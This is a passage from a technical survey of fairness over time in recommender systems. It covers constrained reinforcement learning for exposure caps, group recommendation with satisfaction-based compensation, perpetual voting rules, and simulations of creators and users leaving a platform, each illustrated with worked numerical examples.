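The paper's opening example has four items. A and B are popular, while C and D belong to the *long tail*, the many items that each get little exposure. A fairness rule gives the two groups equal exposure, so every list of two items contains one from each group. If D is more likely than C to get a click, D's score rises and the system keeps choosing D, so C stops appearing even though every list satisfies the rule.

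Suppose the system produces 100 lists. D takes all 100 long-tail places, and A and B get 50 places each. By the original labels, the popular group has had 50% of the exposure. But D now has the most exposure of any item. If the operator relabels the two most exposed items as popular, the popular group becomes D and either A or B, with 75% of the same exposure. A constraint on popularity groups therefore has to specify when the operator assigns the labels.

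Relabelling would stop D from taking the long-tail place, but it might not help C. If D and A are now the popular pair and B attracts more clicks than C, the system fills the long-tail place with B. Once B has had more exposure than A, those two swap labels and A takes the long-tail place, so C may never appear.

### Rewards, costs and a cap

Ge and colleagues treat recommendation as a *constrained Markov decision process*. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a program observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, and it tries to collect the largest total reward over time. The constrained version also attaches a cost to each action and limits the total cost. For a film service, the parts are:

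- **State:** a numerical description of the user and of the last five films the user responded to positively.
- **Action:** a list of *K* films.
- **Reward:** the number of films in the list that get a positive response.
- **Cost:** the number of popular films in the list.

The popular group is the 20% of films with the most exposure so far. Every place in a list counts as one unit of exposure, whatever its position. If popular films may have at most α times as much exposure as long-tail films, a list can contain at most

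α/(1 + α) × *K* = α′*K*

popular films. Ge and colleagues tested α′ at 1, 0.8 and 0.4, which would allow 20, 16 and 8 popular films in a list of 20. The first cap restricts nothing, because no list of 20 can contain more than 20 popular films. Even the strictest cap leaves popular films well ahead. In a catalogue of 100 films, 1,000 recommendations at a 40% share would give the 20 popular films 20 appearances each and the other 80 films 7.5 each. Equal average exposure would require α′ to be 0.2.

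The state does not include each film's current group or its exposure so far. When a film changes groups, the program can adapt only by training on the new costs. The programs that Alamdari and colleagues studied could instead look up the running totals before each decision.

### A limit on the total

A cap at every step would hold each list to α′*K* popular films. The program enforces a weaker condition on the discounted total for a session:

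*C*₁ + γ*C*₂ + γ²*C*₃ + … ≤ α′*K* × (1 + γ + γ² + …),

where *C*₁ is the number of popular films in the first list and γ is the discount factor. If every list respects the cap, adding up the lists gives this inequality. The reverse does not hold. Take 20 lists of ten films each, with a 40% cap and a γ of 0.9, which makes the limit 35.1. A program could show no popular films in the first eight lists and nothing but popular films in the last twelve. Its discounted total would be 30.9, within the limit, although 60% of its recommendations were popular films. The condition also applies to the average over users, so some users could get many more popular films than others.

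To learn under this limit, the program uses three neural networks. One, the *actor*, chooses the films. The other two, called *critics*, estimate future reward and future cost. After each batch of practice sessions, the program searches for the adjustment to the actor that most increases predicted reward, subject to two conditions:

1. The current total cost plus the predicted change must not exceed the limit. If the total is 38 and the limit is 35, the adjustment must cut the predicted cost by at least 3. If the total is 33, the adjustment may add up to 2.
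2. The new behaviour must stay close to the old. Engineers call the permitted range the *trust region*, and they need it because the predictions become unreliable further away.

The program then shrinks the adjustment until it passes both tests. If no small adjustment can cut the cost enough, a single update cannot bring it back under the limit.

### Fewer popular films, but still few films

Ge and colleagues tested the method on two MovieLens datasets. MovieLens 100K has 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users, and MovieLens 1M has about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users. They trained the program on the first 80% of each user's ratings and tested it on the rest. The table gives results for lists of 20 films. NDCG measures ranking quality, here with a maximum of 100, and a lower Gini index means that films get more equal exposure.

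| Dataset and method | Ranking quality | Popular films' share | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100K, standard model, no fairness rule | 5.7 | 100% | 97% |
| 100K, standard model with static fairness method | 4.4 | 91% | 83% |
| 100K, cap of 100% | 9.3 | 86% | 97% |
| 100K, cap of 80% | 7.1 | 66% | 95% |
| 100K, cap of 40% | 2.9 | 37% | 73% |
| 1M, cap of 100% | 6.4 | 92% | 99% |
| 1M, cap of 80% | 5.1 | 71% | 97% |
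| 1M, cap of 40% | 3.5 | 61% | 88% |

With the loosest cap, the program made better recommendations than the standard model and showed fewer popular films. No list could break that cap, so both results must come from the way the program learns. Tightening the cap to 40% on the smaller dataset cut ranking quality by more than two thirds, to about half the standard model's.

On the larger dataset, popular films got 61% of places, although the cap was 40%. The program applies the cap to estimates during training, which evidently did not guarantee that the results would stay within it in the test.

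The Gini column shows the problem from the four-item example. An index of 95% corresponds to 88 of the 1,682 films sharing all the exposure equally and the rest getting none. Tightening the cap from 100% to 80% took 20 percentage points of exposure away from popular films, but gave most of it to a few others. The static method, adapted from Singh and Joachims' work, was less fair between the groups, since it left popular films with 91% of places. But it was fairer between individual films, because its index of 83% corresponds to 286 films sharing the exposure equally.

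### Four hundred recommendations

In a longer test, Ge and colleagues made 400 recommendations in sequence. Their program recommended one film at a time, updating itself and the films' group labels as it went. The static method recommended 100 films in each of four rounds, and the researchers retrained it and relabelled the films only between rounds.

By the end, the constrained program had given popular films a much smaller share of total exposure on both datasets, and its Gini index was much lower. Its ranking quality was consistently better, but its fairness results fluctuated more. The static method's results settled quickly within each round and improved only after relabelling, which suggests that up-to-date labels help.

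But the two methods differed in the films they could choose from as well as in their labels. The constrained program could choose from the whole catalogue, while the static method was limited to the standard model's top 200 films for each user, and that model recommends popular films almost exclusively. The researchers set this limit to reduce computing time. On the smaller dataset, re-ranking 200 candidates for every user took 1.5 hours and re-ranking 800 took 60.5 hours, while the constrained program took about 3 hours for all 1,682 films. They acknowledge that re-ranking is futile when nearly all the candidates are popular, and they left open whether the gap in fairness would eventually disappear. Running the constrained program with labels that changed only every 100 steps would have isolated the effect of relabelling.

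Stored ratings also limit what the 400-step test can show. The average user in the smaller dataset rated 106 films, so most of that user's 400 recommendations could not match a recorded rating. Long-tail films have especially few ratings. As in the video and television tests, the records do not change in response to the program, so the test cannot capture whether a user shown hundreds of obscure films would come to like them or leave. It shows that the program can keep up with labels that its own recommendations change, but not that users would want to watch the newly promoted films.

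### Counting each film's exposure

Mansoury and Mobasher (2023) give a similar example in *Fairness of Exposure in Dynamic Recommendation*. Over five rounds, each group gets half the places in every list, but the same four items get most of the exposure. To fix this, they set a target for each item instead of each group.

The method starts with 40 candidate films for each user and picks ten, keeping each film's number of appearances close to its target while preserving accuracy. In the static version, the target is the number of recommendation places divided by the number of candidate films. The dynamic version divides that target by the film's total exposure so far and rounds the result down. With the 6,040 users in MovieLens 1M, each round has 60,400 places. If 3,020 films are candidates, the static target is 20 appearances per film. In the dynamic version, a film with 5 units of past exposure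 has a target of 4, and a film with 30 units has a target of 0.

Taken literally, this formula soon stops distinguishing between most films. Under the usual exposure formula, the average film in this example gains about 9 units per round, so its target falls to zero after three rounds. From then on, the rule favours only films with no more than 20 units in total. A target based on each film's shortfall, as in Biega and colleagues' accounts for Airbnb listings, would not fall to zero in this way.

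The researchers simulated 600 rounds, adding users' clicks to the data after each one. Both versions brought many more films into the lists than the standard model, but their ranking quality was slightly lower. The dynamic version was only a little fairer than the static one within a single round, but its cumulative exposure was clearly fairer, so checking any one round would have missed most of its advantage.

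The simulated users clicked according to position alone, with a 61% chance of clicking on the first film, 37% on the second and under 1% on the tenth. This isolates the feedback loop well, but it cannot show whether people want the films. It also weakens the finding about ranking quality, because the researchers measured quality on a random fifth of the growing data. At these rates, each user makes about 900 clicks over 600 rounds, compared with an average of 166 real ratings. By the end, the measure may largely reflect how well the model predicts clicks that its own lists produced.

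### When unseen counts as unwanted

The feedback loop also distorts the relevance scores a fairness rule uses. Many recommenders treat an item a user never saw as one the user rejected. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *LTP-MMF*, simulated 100 rounds with 512 users and a program that always found the best balance between predicted clicks and fairness. The worst-off provider still lost out over time, especially when lists were short, because the program relied on these distorted scores.

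Xu and colleagues aim for *max-min fairness*, which means making the exposure of the worst-off provider as high as possible, after allowing for how many items each provider has. Their method, LTP-MMF, ranks items by

predicted chance of a click + fairness adjustment + exploration bonus.

The fairness adjustment favours providers with little exposure, and the bonus is largest for items the system has the least data on. If two items have the same fairness adjustment, one with a predicted click probability of 0.10 and a bonus of 0.30 ranks above one with a probability of 0.35 and a bonus of 0.02. The first item's bonus shrinks as the system collects data on it, and the item then keeps its place only if users click on it or its provider still needs exposure.

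The researchers tested LTP-MMF on Yelp businesses, two categories of Amazon products and games on the Steam platform. They compared it with P-MMF, an existing method that uses the same kind of fairness adjustment without the bonus. In five-item lists on Steam, LTP-MMF raised the click rate from P-MMF's 0.573 to 0.602 and the score for the worst-off provider from 0.547 to 0.603. The gains were larger on Yelp, where the worst-off provider's score rose from 0.225 to 0.386. On the Amazon data, a score combining clicks and fairness rose by only about 1%. Averaged over the four datasets, LTP-MMF beat the best competing method by 5.5% with lists of five but by 1.8% with lists of 20, which leave fewer items unseen.

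On Steam, LTP-MMF did worse than a version without the exploration bonus for roughly the first 25 rounds, so an operator who ended the trial after 20 rounds would have rejected it. After that early period, it did better on both clicks and fairness.

Three features of the test limit what it says about small providers:

- The researchers removed providers with fewer than five items, which eliminated 61% of providers in one Amazon category, 51% in the other and 25% on Steam. Those are the providers that max-min fairness should help most.
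- The fairness totals restart with each batch of users, and the reported score averages the lowest exposure in each batch. It would be the same whether one provider came last every time or a different provider did.
- The click rates came from a model trained on old records, so exploration could not discover an audience that this model had missed.

### Later tests in simulators

Reinforcement learning recommenders are not yet widely used in live services, according to De Pasquale and colleagues. Later researchers have therefore compared these methods mainly in simulators. *Revisiting Fairness-aware Interactive Recommendation* includes a new test of Ge and colleagues' method on short videos. The test measures the difference between the popular and long-tail groups' shares of recommendations, so 0 means each group gets half and 1 means one group gets all of them.

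Ge and colleagues' 2021 method had an average gap of 0.61 on the KuaiRec data, roughly an 80–20 split of exposure between popular and long-tail videos. A program with no fairness objective had a gap of 0.02. On a second dataset, KuaiRand, Ge and colleagues' method averaged 0.31, but its five runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.38. Adding a reward that reflected each video's stage in its life cycle reduced the gaps to 0.43 and 0.25. This comparison comes from researchers who developed a rival method, though they searched for the best settings for each competitor. Even with a gap of zero, the average popular video would get four times as much exposure as the average long-tail one, because only a fifth of videos count as popular.

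Two follow-up studies try to remove the conflict between fairness and user satisfaction. Lu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Begins with State*, argue that popularity distorts the click history from which a program infers a user's tastes. Their method filters out that distortion before choosing items. Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation*, instead guide users' preferences gradually towards long-tail videos. Both report fairer exposure and longer sessions than most or all competing methods.

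The longer sessions follow partly from the simulators' rules for when users leave. In Xia and colleagues' main tests, a simulated user leaves after three popular videos in a row, and Lu and colleagues use a similar rule, so fairness prolongs sessions by assumption. A program could never trigger the three-video rule if it repeatedly showed two popular videos and then one from the long tail, which would give popular videos 67% of the exposure.

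Xia and colleagues' evidence that preferences shift has a related weakness. Their program estimates a user's preference from recent interactions, so showing more long-tail videos can change the estimate even if the user's tastes stay the same. Exposure also remained very concentrated. On KuaiRec, with sessions of up to 30 videos, their method had the lowest Gini index of those tested, but this was still 98.2%, the same as if 60 of the 3,327 videos shared all the exposure equally.

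Results for the same method can also differ greatly between simulators. SAC4IR, an earlier fairness method, averaged a total reward of 18.1 per session in Lu and colleagues' tests and 4.9 in Xia and colleagues', although both used KuaiRec and limited sessions to 30 steps. DNaIR, another earlier method, averaged about 17.5 in both.

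## Groups choosing together: compensating members over successive rounds

Friends who watch a film together every week all get the same recommendation, so the system cannot tailor it to each of them. It can only favor different members' preferences in different weeks. Fairness here is for users, rather than films or companies, and concerns how much influence each friend has over the joint choice.

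Recommenders for groups usually predict each member's score for every film and then combine the scores. The *average* method picks the film with the highest mean score, so a member with unusual tastes can lose out every time. The *least misery* method ranks films by the lowest score any member gives them, which often produces films that everyone finds acceptable but nobody loves. In *Fair Sequential Group Recommendations* (2020), Stratigi, Nummenmaa and colleagues proposed recording how well each recommendation suited each member and giving more influence to whoever was least satisfied in the previous round.

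### Satisfaction, disagreement and the mixing rule

A member's *satisfaction* with one round compares the group's list with the list that member would have received alone:

satisfaction = member's total score for the group's films ÷ member's total score for their own best films.

Both lists have the same length. If Cleo's ten best films have scores that add up to 45, and the group's ten films add up to 27 when scored for Cleo, Cleo's satisfaction is 27/45, or 0.6. *Overall satisfaction* is a member's average satisfaction over all rounds so far, with each round weighted equally. *Group disagreement* is the gap in overall satisfaction between the most and least satisfied members.

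The rule ranks films by

(1 − α) × average score + α × score from the member least satisfied in the previous round.

The weight α is the gap between the highest and lowest satisfaction in the previous round. It is zero in the first round, when the rule is the same as the average method.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo watch one film a week, and each week brings a new thriller, comedy and documentary with these scores:

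| Film | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3.33 |
| Comedy | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 |
| Documentary | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2.67 |

The rule then gives these results:

| Week | α | Extra weight for | Thriller | Comedy | Documentary | Satisfaction (Ana, Ben, Cleo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Nobody | **3.33** | 3.00 | 2.67 | 1, 1, 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | Cleo | 1.47 | 3.00 | **4.53** | 0.2, 0.5, 1 |
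| 3 | 0.8 | Ana | **4.67** | 3.00 | 1.33 | 1, 1, 0.2 |

After three weeks, overall satisfaction is 0.73 for Ana, 0.83 for Ben and 0.47 for Cleo, so disagreement is 0.37. The average method would have chosen three thrillers, and disagreement would have been 0.80. Compensating Cleo lowers the group's mean satisfaction from 0.73 to 0.68.

The friends keep alternating between thrillers and documentaries. After any even number of weeks, their overall satisfaction is 0.60, 0.75 and 0.60. A comedy every week, the choice under least misery, gives the same figures without anyone having a bad evening. The mixing rule compensates for bad evenings after they happen but is not designed to avoid them.

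### A gap that never closes

The least satisfied member in one round can also be the least satisfied in the next, although Stratigi and colleagues state otherwise. Suppose Cleo's score for thrillers is 3.5 instead of 1. The first thriller leaves Cleo with satisfaction of 0.7, so α is only 0.3. In the second week, the thriller scores 3.97 and the documentary 3.37. The thriller wins again, α stays at 0.3, and the same thing happens every week. Cleo is always the least satisfied, but α depends only on the latest gap in satisfaction, so it doesn't rise as Cleo's shortfalls accumulate.

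A later rule, from *Sequential group recommendations based on satisfaction and disagreement scores* (Stratigi, Pitoura and colleagues, 2021), uses more of the group's history. It gives each member a separate weight that combines the shortfall in their overall satisfaction with how far they were behind the most satisfied person in the last round. After the first thriller, Ana's and Ben's weights are zero and Cleo's is positive, so the group watches a documentary in the second week.

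The same paper introduces Average+, which balances members' tastes within a list. It takes the films with the highest average scores, five times as many as the list will hold, and selects the top-scoring one. It then repeatedly adds whichever film leaves the members most equally satisfied with the list as a whole.

### Artificial groups of five

The 2020 study tested the mixing rule on MovieLens ratings. The researchers formed 100 groups of five for each of four patterns of taste, such as four similar people and one who differed. Each round recommended ten films that the group had not been recommended before, and new ratings entered the data between rounds. The table gives results after 15 rounds. The score is the *harmonic mean* of group satisfaction and 1 minus disagreement, an average that is high only when both numbers are high.

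| Tastes in the group | Average | Least misery | Mixing rule, α fixed at 0.4 | Mixing rule, changing α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four similar, one different | 0.672 | 0.617 | 0.713 | 0.725 |
| Three similar, two similar | 0.682 | 0.633 | 0.724 | 0.730 |
| Three similar, two different | 0.662 | 0.590 | 0.706 | 0.712 |
| All different | 0.668 | 0.560 | 0.705 | 0.712 |

The average method satisfied groups slightly more but left much more disagreement. Most of the mixing rule's advantage after 15 rounds came from giving the least satisfied member extra weight, rather than from varying that weight. With α fixed at 0.4, the rule still achieved more than three quarters of its improvement over the average method, although the researchers had chosen 0.4 by searching for the best fixed value.

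The 2021 study added book ratings from Goodreads and groups whose membership changed. With fixed membership, the mixing rule was still the best after 15 rounds on MovieLens, and Average+ was the best on Goodreads. When one member left after every round and a new one joined, the mixing rule fell slightly below the simple average in two of the three MovieLens group types. A newcomer has no record of satisfaction, which raises α to its maximum, so the recommendations keep favoring one person. The rule with individual weights handled these changes better.

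The researchers assembled these artificial groups from strangers' ratings. They used the same predicted scores to choose the films and to measure satisfaction, so their measure would miss any dissatisfaction caused by a wrong prediction. They left a study with real users for future work.

The tests also measured satisfaction with lists of ten films, but friends usually watch one. If every list contained five thrillers and five documentaries, the measure could show balanced satisfaction even if the group chose a thriller every time. A service would have to record what the group watched to know whom to compensate.

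### Learning which rule to use

Since no single rule was best everywhere, Stratigi and two colleagues developed SQUIRREL, a program that uses reinforcement learning to choose a rule for each round. As Hasan, Pervez and colleagues describe in *SQUIRREL 2.0* (2024), the program observes each member's overall satisfaction, picks one of six rules, and receives a reward based on the result. The six include the average method, the mixing rule, the rule with individual weights and Average+. Before the third week in the example, the program would observe satisfaction of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.60.

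The researchers trained the program on 80 groups, each with four similar members and one different one, and tested it on another 20. They compared four rewards. Rewarding group satisfaction alone produced the highest satisfaction but more disagreement than rewards that balanced two aims. One new reward was the share of members for whom the list included at least two films from their own top 20%. This reward produced the lowest group satisfaction when used alone, but when combined with satisfaction it produced slightly less disagreement than the harmonic mean used in the earlier studies. The choice of reward therefore matters, but the results don't show whether switching between rules works better than always using the best one.

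In the earlier tests, disagreement tended to rise over the rounds, partly because the system could not repeat a film and gradually ran out of good ones. In *Evaluating Diversity in Sequential Group Recommendations*, Zulfiqar, Lenzi and Stefanidis (2025) let SQUIRREL recommend the same film more than once, as friends might rewatch a favourite.

### Perpetual voting

Voting theorists study almost the same problem. Martin Lackner introduced *perpetual voting* in 2020 for groups that make a series of decisions without knowing what the later ones will be. In each round, every voter approves one or more options. Voters start with a weight of 1, and the option whose supporters have the most weight in total wins. Lackner and Maly (2021), in *Perpetual Voting*, analyse several ways of updating the weights. Two of them are:

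- **Perpetual PAV:** a voter's weight is 1 ÷ (number of wins + 1), where a win is a round whose outcome the voter approved.
- **Perpetual Reset:** a voter's weight rises by 1 after each loss and returns to 1 after a win.

Lackner and Maly ask what a rule can guarantee for every possible sequence of votes, whereas the film researchers mainly compared average results. The last column shows how Lackner and Maly's three guarantees apply to the mixing rule.

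| Guarantee | Perpetual PAV | Perpetual Reset | Mixing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody loses more than a fixed number of times in a row | No | Yes | No |
| A unanimous choice does not affect other choices | No | No | No |
| With fixed tastes, each option wins in proportion to its supporters | Yes | No | No |

The mixing rule doesn't meet the first guarantee, because in cases like Cleo's satisfaction stays at 0.7 forever. Under Perpetual Reset, no voter in a group of *n* can lose 2*n* − 2 times in a row, so with five friends the longest possible losing run is seven.

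This guarantee would also hold for a film service that asked members which films they would be happy to watch and used Perpetual Reset. The service could fill a list of ten films by treating each place as a round. Each of the five friends would then approve at least one film in any eight places in a row, as long as everyone still approved at least one of the films not yet listed.

The second guarantee prevents someone from influencing decisions by adding uncontroversial ones to the agenda. Suppose Perpetual PAV chooses the films, and all three friends like the first nine. Each then has a weight of 1/10. If Ana and Ben now want thrillers and Cleo wants documentaries, ten thrillers must follow before a documentary can tie, compared with one if the nine agreed films had not been chosen first. The mixing rule has a similar weakness. A film that everyone loves brings the latest gap to zero, so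 if it comes straight after a thriller that Cleo disliked, the rule no longer compensates her for that thriller.

The third guarantee reflects a different idea of fairness, which *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) states as the principle that a given percentage of voters should control the same percentage of decisions. Suppose four friends rate thrillers 5 and documentaries 1, and a fifth does the opposite. The mixing rule alternates between the genres, so the fifth friend gets their preferred genre half the time and everyone's satisfaction averages 0.60. Perpetual PAV chooses four thrillers for every documentary, which gives the four friends an average of 0.84 and the fifth 0.36. The mixing rule equalizes satisfaction between individuals, while proportionality gives a larger subgroup more say, so a group has to decide which it wants before it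 can judge a rule.

Another of Lackner's rules, Perpetual Consensus, meets all three guarantees, but its weights are harder to calculate and explain. Stronger forms of proportionality can conflict. One of five friends has a proportional share of 2.4 films out of 12, so a *lower quota* requires at least two and an *upper quota* allows at most three. According to *Proportional Decisions in Perpetual Voting* (2023), Perpetual Consensus satisfies the upper quota and a rule called Perpetual Phragmén satisfies the lower one. Perpetual Phragmén also meets a stricter condition that no rule can satisfy together with the upper quota.

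These guarantees assume that the same people vote every time. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) studies groups in which artificial delegates stand in for absent voters. If an absence is known in advance, a service can also plan for it. In Torres and colleagues' teaching example, the overworked lecturer is five courses ahead and cannot teach next semester. Giving that lecturer half a course now, instead of none, leaves the two lecturers exactly level afterwards.

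### Gaining by misreporting

A rule that compensates members who seem dissatisfied gives them a reason to exaggerate their dissatisfaction. Suppose Cleo's true rating for thrillers is 3.5, as in the case where the group watches one every week, but Cleo reports 1. The rule now alternates between thrillers and documentaries. Cleo's true satisfaction rises from 0.70 to an average of 0.85, while Ana's falls from 1 to 0.60 and Ben's from 1 to 0.75. Cleo is now the most satisfied of the three, but the system records Cleo as tied with Ana for least satisfied. Under the simple average, the lie would have changed nothing because the thriller would still have won.

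Voters can exploit perpetual voting in a similar way, by not approving a popular film that will win anyway. If Cleo does this for the first two weeks under Perpetual PAV, Cleo's weight stays at 1 while Ana's and Ben's fall to 1/3, so Cleo can outvote them in the third week. If Cleo had voted honestly, all three would have had a weight of 1/3 and the thriller would have won.

The film experiments could not detect such behaviour, because they used ratings people had given for their own purposes. Inferring tastes from what members watch on their own would make lying take more work, but not prevent it. Hasan and colleagues also propose building trust by showing members charts of satisfaction and disagreement, but these would help a strategic member see whether a lie was working.

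Lackner and Maly mention an alternative called *storable votes*, which lets people save votes for the decisions they care about most. A member who uses more votes on one film has fewer left for the next, which discourages members from exaggerating their preferences. But this method relies on everyone planning well, whereas perpetual voting aims to be fair without requiring voters to think strategically.

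### Whether satisfaction is comparable

The mixing rule treats a satisfaction of 0.6 as the same for Ana as for Cleo. Dividing by each member's own best list gives two people the same satisfaction if one's scores are all half the other's, but not if one's scores are all higher by a fixed amount. Suppose Ana gives favourite films 5 and disliked ones 3, while Cleo gives 3 and 1. Each loses two points when the other chooses, but Ana's satisfaction falls to 0.60 and Cleo's to 0.33. The rule would treat Cleo as worse off, although Ana may just be a more generous rater. In the experiments, each prediction started from the member's own average rating, which preserves such differences.

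Dividing a member's score by their best available score can also hide disappointment. If a member likes none of the films and their best option scores 2, they count as fully satisfied when the group watches it. No calculation with ratings can show whether a bad evening matters as much to someone who comes mainly for the company as to someone who comes for the film.

Perpetual voting needs less information because voters only state which options they approve. It still relies on comparing people, since it counts one voter's win as equal to another's. A voter who approves every tolerable option wins often, and so loses influence to one who approves only favourites.

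When users get separate recommendations, an auditor can avoid such comparisons by checking whether each user, going by their own tastes, would prefer someone else's recommendations. Friends who watch together all get the same recommendations, so an auditor using this check would find nothing wrong even if Cleo lost every week.

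## Creators and users who leave: judging fairness by long-term outcomes

Creators and users may leave a platform if they keep losing out, so De Pasquale and colleagues judge fairness by the state of the system after months of recommendations, including who is still there and what they can find. On this view, the exposure target that a fast controller tries to meet is only a means to the best long-term result. They also argue that pursuing fairness over time can improve a platform's overall performance.

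### Three creators and 210 users

Their main example has three creators and three groups of users, and each user gets one recommendation. The table shows how relevant each creator is to each group.

| User group | Number of users | Creator 1 | Creator 2 | Creator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If the platform recommends by relevance alone, groups 1 and 2 see Creator 1 and group 3 sees Creator 2, so relevance is 0.9 for every user. Creator 1 receives 200/210 of the exposure (95%), Creator 2 receives 10/210 (5%) and Creator 3 receives none.

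Creators who get too little exposure tend to leave. The simulation sets the chance that a creator stays at

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−100 × (exposure − 0.10))).

This curve rises steeply around 10% of the exposure. A creator with 8% of the exposure has a 12% chance of staying, one with 10% has a 50% chance, and one with 12% has an 88% chance. Creator 2's chance is only 0.5%. Once Creator 2 leaves, the best remaining choice for group 3 is Creator 1, so the group's future utility drops from 0.9 to 0.2.

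Total relevance across all 210 users falls only from 189 to 182 (less than 4%), so an operator who tracked only the total could easily overlook a group that had lost 78% of its utility.

### Guaranteeing exposure or opportunity

De Pasquale and colleagues compare two remedies. A *minimum-exposure rule* guarantees every creator a certain share of all recommendations. A *minimum-opportunity rule* divides the number of users who see a creator by that creator's total relevance to all users, and sets a floor for the result. Creator 2's total relevance is 100 × 0.1 + 100 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.9 = 59, and Creator 3's is 1. The same opportunity floor therefore guarantees 59 times as many recommendations to Creator 2 as to Creator 3.

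The next table applies the paper's formulas to an exposure floor of 12% and an opportunity floor of 0.427, which gives Creator 2 the same 12% exposure.

| | No rule | Exposure floor | Opportunity floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator 2's exposure | 4.8% | 12% | 12% |
| Creator 3's exposure | 0% | 12% | 0.2% |
| Chance that Creator 2 stays | 0.5% | 88% | 88% |
| Chance that Creator 3 stays | Almost none | 88% | Almost none |
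| Total relevance now | 189 | 158.7 | 181.0 |

Under both rules, about 15 members of group 2 see Creator 2 instead of Creator 1, and each loses 0.5. The exposure rule also shows Creator 3 to about 25 people who have no interest in that creator's work, which accounts for three quarters of that rule's total loss.

The opportunity rule is better here because Creator 3 has little to offer anyone. The exposure rule can be better if relevance scores miss part of a creator's value. De Pasquale and colleagues give the example of the only creator presenting some political viewpoint, and they note that creators may improve with enough support. The opportunity rule also depends on accurate relevance scores. If the model estimated Creator 2's relevance at half its true value, the same floor would guarantee Creator 2 only 6% of the exposure, and Creator 2 would have a 1.8% chance of staying.

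An exposure floor set slightly too low can reduce relevance while doing little to keep creators on the platform. A floor of 8% would reduce total relevance by about 10%, but Creators 2 and 3 would each have only a 12% chance of staying.

### Whether the platform gains

In the example, the opportunity rule helps group 3 but slightly lowers total relevance. If Creator 2 leaves, total relevance is 182 from then on. Under the opportunity rule it is 181, because the platform must keep showing Creator 2 to members of group 2 who would prefer Creator 1. Group 3 gains 7 units, and the other users lose about 8.

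The result changes if group 3 has 20 members instead of 10. Creator 2 then needs only about six extra viewers to reach 12%, and total relevance is about 194 with the rule, compared with 184 if Creator 2 leaves. Whether the fairness rule increases total relevance therefore depends on how many people want the niche content and how close its creator is to leaving.

The guarantee's effect also depends on the shape of the retention curve, which De Pasquale and colleagues chose for illustration. With a threshold of 3% instead of 10%, Creator 2 would have an 85% chance of staying without any rule. If the curve were ten times less steep, the 12% guarantee would have a much weaker effect, raising the chance from 37% to 55%. Models in which creators leave for lack of exposure are common, according to *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024), but the threshold on a real platform has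 to be estimated from data.

Kiyohara, Yao and Dean (2025), in *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics*, studied creator and viewer populations that can grow as well as shrink. In their model, exposure attracts creators, a larger pool of creators offers better content, and better content attracts viewers. At each step, each population moves part of the way towards the size that current conditions can support. If a platform has 1,000 creators but enough exposure for only 600, and a tenth of the gap closes per step, 960 creators remain after the first step.

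One study compared three policies. The greedy policy recommends whatever is best for viewers now, the uniform policy gives every group of creators equal exposure, and the look-ahead policy estimates how its choices will change the populations. In a simulation with 20 groups of viewers and 20 of creators, the look-ahead policy did best. The greedy policy lost creators and eventually produced less total viewer satisfaction than even the uniform policy.

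The result changed when Kiyohara and colleagues used the KuaiRec video data to estimate how much a larger pool of creators improves the best available video. In that test, the greedy policy beat the uniform one, and the best policy was a mixture of 60% look-ahead and 40% greedy. They also proved that the greedy policy is best in the long run if extra exposure and extra creators bring steady returns that are the same for every group. Spreading exposure helps when returns differ between groups or level off as a group grows. Even in the KuaiRec test, the researchers assumed how exposure affects the number of creators and how satisfaction affects the number of viewers.

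### A balanced population that becomes lopsided

Users can leave too. In another example from De Pasquale and colleagues, a platform starts with 1,000 users, 495 in group 1 and 505 in group 2. Members of group 2 are slightly more interested in the platform's content, so they have a 50% chance of getting a recommendation, compared with 40% for group 1. Anyone who doesn't get one leaves and is immediately replaced by a new user, whose chance of belonging to each group equals that group's current share of the population.

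If every user faces this decision once per round, group 1's expected share follows the rule

new share = old share − 0.1 × old share × (1 − old share),

where 0.1 is the difference between the two groups' chances.

| Rounds | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1's share of users | 49.5% | 26% | 11% | 4% |

Over the same period, the average user's chance of getting a recommendation rises from 45% to almost 50%, because the group with the lower chance is disappearing. A survey of current users would suggest that the service had improved.

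Much of this collapse comes from the assumption that newcomers resemble existing users. If half of newcomers always belonged to group 1, its share would settle at about 45%. If newcomers do resemble existing users, the timing of a remedy matters. A platform that gave both groups equal chances from the tenth round onwards would keep group 1 at around 26%. To restore the original balance, it would have to serve group 1 better than group 2 for a while.

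### Biased ratings

A platform can also disadvantage people who stay. Smit and Santos (2026), in *Fairness Dynamics in Digital Economy Platforms with Biased Ratings*, modelled a marketplace for services such as rides or rented rooms, with 20 providers from a dominant group and 20 from a marginalized one. Each provider chooses between high and low effort, and users rate the service as good or bad. Some users rate a marginalized provider's high-effort work as bad. Providers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more within their own group.

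Favouring well-rated providers can help the marginalized group at first. In one simulation, users saw ten providers at a time and wrongly gave marginalized providers a bad rating 30% of the time. When the platform reserved five of the ten places for well-rated providers, usually only the dominant group put in high effort. When it reserved all ten, both groups did, because good ratings were then valuable enough to justify the effort.

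Beyond a certain point, though, favouring high ratings mainly hides providers with undeserved bad ratings. With lists of 20 and an error rate of 15%, each additional place reserved for well-rated providers improved service for users, but the earnings gap between the two groups narrowed at first and then widened.

Reserving some of those places for well-rated marginalized providers largely removed this conflict, with almost no effect on users. The best number of reserved places was three at an error rate of 15% and nine at 50%. But when bias was low and the platform reserved far too many places, providers in the dominant group had little reason to make an effort, and service got worse. Smit and Santos found that reserving a cautious number of places was still better than reserving none when the estimate of bias was very uncertain. Their model keeps the number of providers fixed, so it shows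 how ratings affect effort and earnings but not who would leave.

### Popularity over fifty rounds

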